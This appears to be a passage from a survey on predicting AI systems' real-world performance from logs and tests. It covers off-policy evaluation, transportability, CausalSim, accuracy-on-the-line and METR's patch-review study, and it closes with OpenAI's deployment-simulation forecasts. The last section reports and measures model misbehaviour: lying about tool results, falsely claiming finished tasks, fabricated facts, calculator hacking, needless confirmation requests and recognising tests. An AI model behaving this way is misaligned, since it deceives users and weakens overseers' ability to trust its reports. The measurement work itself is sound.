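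The method assumes that the grader makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings. This assumption could fail in the cases that matter most, because two texts that differ only in a negation can have very similar representations, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. For example, "Mix these two cleaning products" and "never mix these two cleaning products" might have similar representations.

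One difficulty is deciding what counts as the same action. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) note that an agent's actions are often implicit in the text it writes. "Paris" and "The answer is Paris" are different token sequences with different probabilities, but a user would treat them as the same answer. Pona and colleagues therefore use high-level features of an action instead of its exact words.

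Weighting is better suited to an agent with a short list of possible actions. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies the correction to an agent that can search, read a passage, verify a claim or give a final answer. To see where another choice would have led, the method restores the agent's situation at an earlier step and continues from there. The log must contain the true probability of each choice, and the saved snapshot must reproduce the environment exactly, including things the agent can't see, such as counters inside the tools and the search index in use.

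Liu and colleagues tried off-policy evaluation on complete runs of language-model agents that shop on a website, answer questions or carry out tasks in text-based worlds. The weights that correct whole runs for the difference between the old and new agents spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The standard estimators did poorly even with the old model's token probabilities, which an outside developer often couldn't get. In six tests, the average rank correlation with real performance was −0.61 for importance weighting and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator. A variant that divides by the sum of the weights had a correlation of 0.48, but they attribute its good results to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

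Their alternative is to learn a simulator of the environment from the logged runs. The new agent chooses an action, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the task ends. A separate part of the simulator predicts the reward. The correlation averaged 0.82 and was positive in all six tests.

These tests are small and probably quite easy. Five of them compare only five versions of an agent, which take a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Someone who assumed that more random actions lead to worse results might have ranked them about as well. Liu and colleagues report only rankings, so the tests don't show whether an agent predicted to succeed 70% of the time would do so. Using the simulator also requires a model of the environment, which importance weighting does not.

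### Reweighting by population

Sometimes the policy stays the same but the requests change. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of short requests and 60% of long ones. If 80% of requests are short, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. A new customer sends 30% short requests and 70% long ones. If the success rate for each length doesn't change, the system will succeed on 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5% of that customer's requests.

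Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied when a result from one population can be carried over to another, which they call transportability. The formula for the simplest case is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The star marks the target population, y is the outcome and z is the group, such as short or long requests. do(x) means that somebody sets the action to x, as in an experiment, instead of observing cases where it happened to be x. The success rates within groups come from the source environment, and only the mix of groups comes from the target. A developer can therefore make the prediction before the system has handled any of the new customer's requests, if the customer can say what share of them are long.

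This also amounts to weighting each logged request by P*(z) / P(z), which is 0.375 for short requests and 3.5 for long ones. The effective sample size is 39% of the log, so 1,000 logged requests count as about 390.

The assumption that success rates within groups stay the same can easily fail. If the logged long requests were mostly documents to summarise and the new customer's are mostly code to debug, the success rate on long requests might be 40% instead of 60%, and the overall rate would be 56.5% instead of 70.5%. Splitting long requests into documents and code would fix this problem, but each split leaves fewer records in each group, and there may always be another difference that nobody measured.

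The groups should also be based on something the system doesn't influence, such as request length, since the user writes the request before the system does anything. The number of turns in a conversation is unsuitable because a model that answers badly may need more turns, so a mix of conversation lengths measured under an old model may be wrong for a new one.

Pearl and Bareinboim want researchers to state assumptions like these explicitly. They complain that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing what might go wrong looks careful while stating an assumption invites criticism. To make assumptions explicit, they use a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks which parts may differ between the two populations. Any unmarked part is assumed to work the same way in both. In the example, the diagram would mark request length but not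 success.

A question is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data give the same answer to it. The two short programs that leave the same trace on 8 processors but behave differently on 32 show how a question can fail this test. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding from a selection diagram whether the parts that stay the same are enough to carry the result over. For some diagrams they aren't, and then no formula will work without further assumptions.

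A small sample from the target is sometimes enough to test an assumption of this kind. Landesberg and Narayan had a cheap AI grader score every response. They used a sample of the logging model's responses to learn how to convert the cheap grader's scores into GPT-5's, then applied the same conversion to the other models. It worked for the larger model, the copy and the model with a new system prompt, but it overrated the unhelpful version by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models had answered the same prompts, so a check for changes in the inputs would have found nothing. Landesberg and Narayan recommend getting 50 to 200 of the expensive grades for each new model before relying on an old conversion.

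### Recovering the hidden conditions

The transport formula can be used only if the groups are measured. A video player's log doesn't record the capacity of the network path, so sessions can't be grouped by it. CausalSim, which Alomar and colleagues developed for this situation, estimates such hidden conditions and uses them to generate the trace that a new algorithm would have recorded. It relies on Puffer's random assignment of users to algorithms, which gives every algorithm the same distribution of hidden conditions.

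In the simplest case, recorded speed is the product of two numbers, one for the size of the video chunk and one for the network path. Suppose one algorithm always requests small chunks and records an average speed of 2 Mbit/s, while another always requests large chunks and records 3 Mbit/s. Random assignment makes the paths equally good on average, so requesting a large chunk must multiply the recorded speed by 1.5. We can then work out that a user who recorded 4 Mbit/s with a small chunk would have recorded 6 Mbit/s with a large one, without knowing the capacity of that user's path or making a second recording from it. Without random assignment, the ratio might be 1.5 only because users with faster paths got the second algorithm.

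Real paths are often too complicated for a single ratio to describe. In the earlier example, where every download loses half a second at the start, switching from a 2 Mbit chunk to a 16 Mbit chunk multiplies the recorded speed by 2.4 on an 8 Mbit/s path but only by 1.4 on a 2 Mbit/s path. Alomar and colleagues prove that recovery is still possible if a few hidden numbers describe each moment, but it requires more measurements of each moment and more algorithms that behave differently. With two possible actions and two hidden numbers, for example, their theorem requires at least two measurements and four algorithms. The exact calculation easily fails when the data only roughly fit this pattern, so in practice CausalSim uses three neural networks instead.

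The first network estimates the hidden conditions for each chunk from the recorded speed and the chosen quality. The second takes this estimate and tries to identify which algorithm the user had. The third predicts the next buffer level from the current one, the chosen quality and the estimated conditions. Training adjusts the first network to make the third as accurate as possible and the second as inaccurate as possible:

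loss = prediction error − κ × (error in identifying the algorithm)

The constant κ sets the balance between the two goals. Without the second term, the first network could pass on the recorded speed, and the third could learn to divide chunk size by speed, the rule that gave wrong predictions in ordinary replay. The second term discourages this because recorded speeds differ between algorithms and so help the second network identify the algorithm, which training penalises. Without the first term, the estimate could be the same number for every chunk, which would hide the algorithm but also contain no information about the path.

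To simulate a new algorithm, CausalSim estimates the conditions for each chunk in a recorded session. The new algorithm chooses a quality, the third network predicts the resulting buffer level, and the algorithm uses that level for its next choice.

Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to predict the three stall rates that the other two methods had predicted badly. Its errors ranged from 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay and 29% to 187% for the uncorrected neural network. CausalSim ranked the two versions of BOLA in the wrong order, but their stall rates were close. In the simulation of jobs on eight servers, it cut the median error in processing time from 124.3% to 24.4%. An error of 24% could still be too high for someone who needs to know how many servers to buy.

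When the old and new algorithms made similar choices, the uncorrected neural network was often slightly more accurate than CausalSim, so the correction is not always worth making.

### A test on live users

It is easier to test a method on an algorithm that has already run than on a new one, but researchers can then adjust the method until its predictions match the known results. Alomar and colleagues therefore also tested CausalSim on an algorithm that no user had tried.

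In the Puffer data, BOLA1 stalled 82% more than its rival, BBA. The CausalSim paper suggests that BOLA1 may just have had bad settings. It describes two days of simulations covering more than 150 variants of the two algorithms. CausalSim predicted that the retuned version of BOLA1 chosen from these would stall less than BBA and have slightly better picture quality. Ordinary replay predicted that every version of BOLA1 would stall more than BBA, and that the chosen one would stall 1.34 times as much.

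When they ran that version on Puffer, it stalled 0.7 times as often as BBA. CausalSim had predicted a ratio of about 0.63, while replay had wrongly predicted more stalling than BBA. Picture quality seemed similar to BBA's, though the measurements were too uncertain to show which was better.

The test covered only one new algorithm, because other researchers also use Puffer. The users and networks had also changed since the original recordings, so Alomar and colleagues could compare only the ratio of the two stall rates, not the rates themselves. A ratio is enough to choose between two algorithms, but expecting the old ratio to hold for new users is itself an assumption about transport. It could fail if one algorithm performs much better than the other on slow networks and the share of slow networks changes.

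CausalSim still needs the hidden conditions to be independent of the system's actions. One user's choice of video quality won't change the capacity of a network link, so the assumption is reasonable for streaming. It fails for changes to how the network routes data, because a different route has different conditions. Alomar and colleagues give another example from processor design, where changing the branch predictor, which guesses the instructions a program will need next, also changes what is in the cache. The cache state from the old recording therefore can't be reused.

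### Actions and conditions missing from the log

None of these corrections can supply evidence about actions or conditions that are missing from the trace. Weighting can only adjust results that were logged, and the transport formula has no success rate to use for a group missing from the source. CausalSim will produce a prediction for a chunk ten times larger than any in the log, or for a network outage unlike any recorded, but that prediction can't be checked against the data.

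Sometimes the missing part is small enough not to matter. Suppose the new policy in the first example chooses A 5% of the time, B 90% and the unlogged action C 5%. A and B contribute 58 percentage points of success. C contributes between 0 and 5, so the overall rate is between 58% and 63%, apart from sampling error. That is good enough for a developer who needs at least 50%.

The same calculation is much less useful for rare harms. If the logged actions cause serious harm in 1 in 10,000 requests, and the new policy chooses an unlogged action 5% of the time, its overall harm rate could be anything from about 1 in 10,000 to just over 1 in 20.

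A little randomness in the old system would have made the range of success rates much narrower. If the logging policy had chosen C at random for 1% of its 1,000 requests, there would be about ten results for C. The success rate estimated from those ten would have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but because C makes up only 5% of the new policy's choices, this would add less than 1 point of uncertainty to the overall success rate. Ten results would barely improve the estimate of rare harm, since an action that causes harm once in a hundred uses would probably cause none in ten. Trying an action at random is also unacceptable if it might delete a customer's files, though it is fine if the worst outcome is a paused video.

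## Whether AI test scores carry over to new data and tasks

A developer can have thousands of test results for a trained model and still not know which features of the input it relies on. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example. If the cows in a set of photos usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model can learn to label any animal on grass a cow. It will score well on more photos from the same collection, and so will a model that has learned what cows look like. The developer can distinguish the two models only by testing them on unusual photos, such as a cow on a beach.

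Nobody can identify the shortcut by inspecting the model's weights, so a developer has to infer from test results what the model has learned. This becomes a problem under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in testing. Reweighting the old results for the new mix of animals wouldn't help, because the model's success rate on cows has also changed.

In some training data, the shortcut even improves predictions. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which appeared around lesions that doctors already considered cancerous. The ink helps on test images from the same source, but it won't be there if the model is used before a doctor has judged the lesion.

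### Scores that fall on a line

Older theory uses the difference between two datasets to limit how much a model's accuracy can change from one to the other. When the datasets differ a lot, the limit allows almost any result. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a much more regular pattern across more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, then measured their accuracy on held-out examples from it and on the second dataset.

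Plotting one accuracy against the other often gave nearly a straight line, especially after a probit transform of both. The transform, written Φ⁻¹, turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point can remove half of the remaining errors. The line is then:

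Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photos in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later collection made in much the same way. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a = 0.768 and b = −0.287 for this pair. A new model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a probit of 1.645, so the line gives 0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287 = 0.976, which corresponds to 83.6% on CIFAR-10.2. For a model with 90% on CIFAR-10, the line predicts 75.7%, so the gap between the two models grows from 5 points to about 8.

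Predicting the ranking takes less information than predicting these percentages. If the line slopes upward and models lie close to it, the model that scores higher on the familiar data will usually score higher on the new data too, so ranking them doesn't require knowing a or b. Predicting 83.6% requires both numbers, and fitting them requires testing other models on labelled new data.

Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the new data. They explain how this could happen with a simplified problem in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. For a linear classifier, the probit of its accuracy is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the classifier's boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If these distances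 are multiplied by α and the spread by γ in the new data, every classifier's probit is multiplied by α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

In this theory, the line disappears if the shift affects some directions in the data more than others, because classifiers that rely on different directions then lose different amounts of accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photos. The line had an R² of only 0.44 when the noise was equal in all directions, where 1 means every model lies exactly on the line. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photos.

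### Estimating the line without labels

A hospital may have thousands of new scans but no diagnoses to check a model's answers against. It can sometimes still estimate the line relating models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data. To do this, it measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy on familiar and new data lay on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

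The simplest version of the method measures how often each pair of models agrees on the familiar data and on the new data, and fits a line to the probit-transformed rates. It then uses that line to predict each model's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the familiar data. A more elaborate version also uses each model's own agreement rates on the new data. If the agreement rates don't lie on a line, the developer knows not to trust the prediction.

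| New data | Fit of the accuracy line (R²) | Average error of the elaborate version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog | 0.995 | 1.5 points |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 1.3 |
| ImageNetV2, new photos collected like those in ImageNet | 0.997 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 3.9 |
| Wildlife photos from new camera locations | 0.738 | 5.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.263 | 5.5 |

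Baek and colleagues say that the average error is at most 2 points where agreement lies on a line, but their own results for CIFAR-10.2 are worse. The agreement line for that dataset has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it predicts 87.6%, which is 4 points above the 83.6% from the accuracy line. Checking whether agreement lies on a line would not have revealed this error, because the agreement rates fit their line almost perfectly (R² of 0.996) even though the accuracy line was different.

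A developer can use the method without a large collection of models. Baek and colleagues also applied it to copies of a single model saved during training, with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 (another collection like CIFAR-10.2) and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. But the match between the two lines held only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues cannot fully explain it. There is also no general reason why agreement should track accuracy. For example, two models that both use grass to recognise cows will agree on a wrong answer for the cow on the beach.

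### Models with equal scores

When models had to detect breast cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data, even their ranking by accuracy didn't carry over. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models apparently depended on those details much more than others.

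Such differences can come from the random seed alone. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier, each with a different seed, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. On ordinary ImageNet photos, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The copies' scores on ordinary photos did not reliably predict which copies would do better on corrupted ones.

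This is compatible with the line that Miller and colleagues found across thousands of models, because their models ranged from very weak to very strong, and small departures from the line hardly affect a plot that covers such a range. The line gives the same prediction for all models with the same score on the familiar data, so only the departures matter when choosing among them. A test score can therefore be good evidence that a model scoring 90% will beat one scoring 70% on new data, but nearly useless for choosing among 50 models that all score 76%.

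A larger classifier that had first learned from 300 million other images did much better, but its 30 copies still differed in accuracy on altered photos. They averaged 55.5% on pixelated photos, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On photos with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller model.

The same study trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave probabilities that were about equally reliable for the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth. Results from ten copies of a skin-condition model also varied more within some skin types than overall, though chance could explain most of that variation. These tests imitated conditions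 of use but didn't follow any patients, so they show that equally good models can behave differently in a clinic, but not how often this happens.

### When better scores predict worse results

A positive correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new data can hide a negative one on part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Accuracy on the familiar images had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all the new images. But on a subset of 55,000 new images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on that subset.

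A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose two models look at 100 new images.

| | Correct on 77 images | Correct on the other 23 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Stronger model | 57 | 20 | 77 |

The stronger model classifies 9 more images correctly overall, but it does worse on a group of 77 that makes up more than three quarters of the images. A hospital whose patients resemble that group would be better off with the weaker model.

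Salaudeen and colleagues found their subsets by searching for the images that would make the correlation as low as possible. Such a search can find patterns that are just noise, so they checked the result on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images weren't simply the hardest ones. In the chest X-rays, models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the membrane around the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. Subsets with a clear downward slope were smaller in other collections, and in one set of drawings they covered only 6% of the images.

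The search requires labels for the new images, so a hospital without labels can't use it. But it shows that an average over many kinds of patients is weak evidence about any one kind.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the upward line has seemed so common because popular benchmarks contain few changes that would make a shortcut harmful. In the cow example, new photos of cows on different grass would test whether a model copes with new photos, but the shortcut would still work. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

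The size of a shift in the data sometimes predicts a system's accuracy after the shift better than its accuracy on familiar data does. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data from several sources, where the shift changes how often each label comes from each source. Across five training runs with different seeds, accuracy on the worst-served group in familiar data didn't predict accuracy on the worst-served group after the shift. However, accuracy after the shift varied linearly with α, a number that describes the shift. The paper suggests creating artificial shifts with several values of α, measuring accuracy at each, and using the resulting line to predict accuracy at other values. Developers can do this before release, but they need to know roughly what α will be in use, and the evidence comes from only five runs.

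### From image classifiers to language models

All these methods require knowing which data are familiar to a model, which is harder to determine if the model was first trained on other data. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers first trained on ImageNet sometimes stayed on the same line as the others, but followed a different one for wildlife photos. Models that classified CIFAR-10 photos without any training on CIFAR-10 also had their own line, with a smaller drop on the new collection. A large language model has learned from so much text that its users, and often its developer, cannot tell whether a question about tax law is new to it.

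*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method in which a language model rates what each question demands on 18 rubrics. The rubrics cover abilities such as reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Comparing these ratings with a model's past successes and failures gives a profile of its abilities. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions that need level 2 reasoning, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, as long as they need no specialist knowledge. Its reasoning ability is about level 3, so it will probably fail a tax question that needs level 4 reasoning, even if it has never been tested on tax.

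Zhou and colleagues tried this with 15 language models and 63 tasks. A predictor that used the ratings did better than both a predictor that used a numerical representation of the question's text and a language model trained to make the same predictions. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data.

Those new tasks still came from benchmarks, whose questions have checkable answers. The ratings can also miss the difference that causes a failure. Recognizing a cow on a beach is no harder for a person than recognizing one in a field, so the two photos would probably get similar ratings, and a predictor based on those ratings would predict the same chance of success on both.

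The conditions of a test also affect the absolute score. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that details as small as the spacing in a prompt can change a language model's score substantially. They consider stable rankings across many evaluations more trustworthy than individual scores. But rankings aren't always stable. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which standard learning algorithms ranked differently on two supposedly equivalent versions of a task.

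Cherep and colleagues also describe simulated walking robots for which a simple repeating movement, made without using sensors, scored about as well as learned controllers. When other researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers did much worse, while the simple movement was unaffected. The original scores were accurate, but they didn't show that the learned controllers depended on clean sensor readings.

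### Passing the tests and being useful

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice. Programming is a good place to measure part of this gap because automatic tests can grade code and the software's maintainers can then judge the same code.

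In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code was ready to use as it stood. Reviewers usually found missing tests, poor documentation or code that didn't meet the project's standards, which the human-written tests didn't check. The 38% is a rough estimate because there were only 18 tasks.

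METR followed with a larger study in 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, where an agent's patch, or code change, is judged by automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and said whether they would accept them.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%, so METR divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68. An approval rate of 51%, for example, would count as 75%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

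This comparison is fairer than comparing the raw approval rate with the test score, because the maintainers' inconsistency also lowers the raw rate. It probably still understates what the agents could do with help, since they had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their patches after a review. It also covers only three projects, and agents from 2024 and 2025.

Such a gap may not matter to someone choosing between two agents. If the agents pass 60% and 70% of the tests and maintainers accept half of the passing patches from each, the final rates are 30% and 35%, and the second agent is still better. But if maintainers accept only 40% of the second agent's passing patches, perhaps because it writes messier code, its final rate falls to 28% and the order reverses. The acceptance rate therefore needs checking for each new agent, as Landesberg and Narayan's score conversion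 did for each new model.

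## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A test score can also poorly predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because developers pick many test questions for their difficulty. OpenAI, for example, tests new models on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's harassment policy in 21% of its replies to one set of these prompts, but in about 0.063% of its replies to ChatGPT users. To predict the rate among users before release, a developer needs to test the model on prompts in roughly the proportions in which users send them.

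In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI take those prompts from recorded conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has the unreleased model write new replies to conversations that users had with its predecessor, and uses the share of bad replies as the forecast.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, it keeps only the conversation up to and including that message. This part, called the prefix, may contain several earlier user messages and GPT-5.2 replies. A conversation with ten user messages is ten times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one, which suits a forecast stated per 100,000 replies.

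GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. For each kind, they write and then freeze instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast rate. After release, the same graders read a sample of real GPT-5.4 replies. The researchers then check whether the list was complete, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were to the real rates.

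In symbols, the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour, c, is

forecast rate = Σₕ D_Y(h) · P(c | h, X)

Let X be the new model and Y the old one. D_Y(h) is the share of conversations with the old model that begin with prefix h, and P(c | h, X) is the probability that the new model shows misbehaviour c after that prefix. Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula applies old success rates to a new mix of cases. Deployment simulation does the reverse, measuring the new model's behaviour directly on the old mix of conversations. It needs no importance weights because the new model is available to write its own replies.

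The forecast can therefore fail if the mix of conversations changes after release, or if the model behaves differently in the replay than in the product. The model might behave differently because it recognises the replay as a test, although GPT-5.2 took simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

The first risk includes a form of the exogenous trace assumption, because the replay reuses later user messages that depend on what the old model wrote. Suppose the old model often misread a certain request and users replied with angry corrections. The replay includes many of those corrections. If the new model understands the request the first time, users will send far fewer, and any misbehaviour the corrections provoke will be rarer than forecast.

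The simulation is also open-loop. It stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to that reply or whether one mistake would lead to another. Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

### The conversations and the comparisons

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information automatically removed. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues could forecast three of these four models, because each forecast needs conversations from the model's predecessor. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

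The conversations all came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they involved the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and API developers. They also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the main study. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a company's customer-service agent built on the same model would behave.

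The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content, such as hate, graphic violence, or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The misalignment categories are refined versions of those in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, an OpenAI post from December 2025. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, and for the misalignment categories it also read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

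Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but both can still be wrong. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both samples, the forecast and the observed rate can both be 100 per 100,000 while the real rate is 200.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler forecasts. The first was that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The second was based on scores on the difficult prompts, which exist for nine of the content categories. They converted these scores into rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of score and rate for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

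A line fitted to only three points can be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4, and deployment simulation had predicted 12.0.

### Whether rates would rise or fall

To predict whether a rate will rise or fall, the researchers compare simulated rates for the old and new models, so a bias that affects both distorts the comparison less. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the real harassment rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000, while the simulated rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6. The predicted direction was right, but the predicted increase was much too small.

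Nine categories and three new models give 27 directions to predict.

| Size of the real change | Right with deployment simulation | Right with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Deployment simulation also predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly across all 20 categories, including those with no difficult prompts. Its one error among the 13 was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became more common although both methods predicted a decrease. Neither method did much better than guessing on small changes, but this matters less because developers have less reason to act on them.

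Part of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category, extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts in that category, so those prompts predicted no change three times, and each prediction counted as a miss. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. A test that every model passes while the behaviour becomes more common in use still has a real weakness, but the other prompt sets did better than 54% suggests.

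The size of the real change is also unknown before release, so a developer can't tell which forecasts belong in the first row. The developer can, however, see the size of the predicted change. By the paper's rounded rates, 12 of the 27 forecasts showed a change by a factor of at least 1.5, and 10 of those had the right direction. The sample is small, but it suggests that a large predicted change deserves attention.

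### How close the forecast rates were

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the 60 combinations of category and new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

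Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a forecast that gets these differences only roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. In real GPT-5.4 traffic, for example, fabricated facts were about 150 times as common as remarks in the model's reasoning about being in a test. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, but the largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the old rates.

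The averages hide large differences between categories, as these examples show.

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
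| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best forecast here is for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But a developer who trusted the forecast in the last row would have thought that calculator hacking, a form of dishonesty described below, had almost disappeared when it had tripled.

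Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing changes. It scores each forecast by how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct:

score = −[k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)] / n

Here p is the forecast rate, n the number of graded replies and k the number flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test provides no evidence that the simulation is more accurate. To calculate the p-value, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 differences in score in every possible combination. In about 66% of the combinations, the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average.

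A few categories largely determine that average, because errors on common misbehaviour add most to the score. The simulation gained about as much in the category for lying about tools as it lost in the one for fabricated facts, and it also lost on calculator hacking. Without the fabricated facts category, its average would have beaten that of the old rates. So the test is also weak evidence that the old rates are better.

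Williams and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and to a fixed bias in the simulation that matters most where the rate changed little. In the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8. In the other 9 categories, it came closer in only 3. This split favours the simulation in the first group, though, because the old rate is bound to be wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5.

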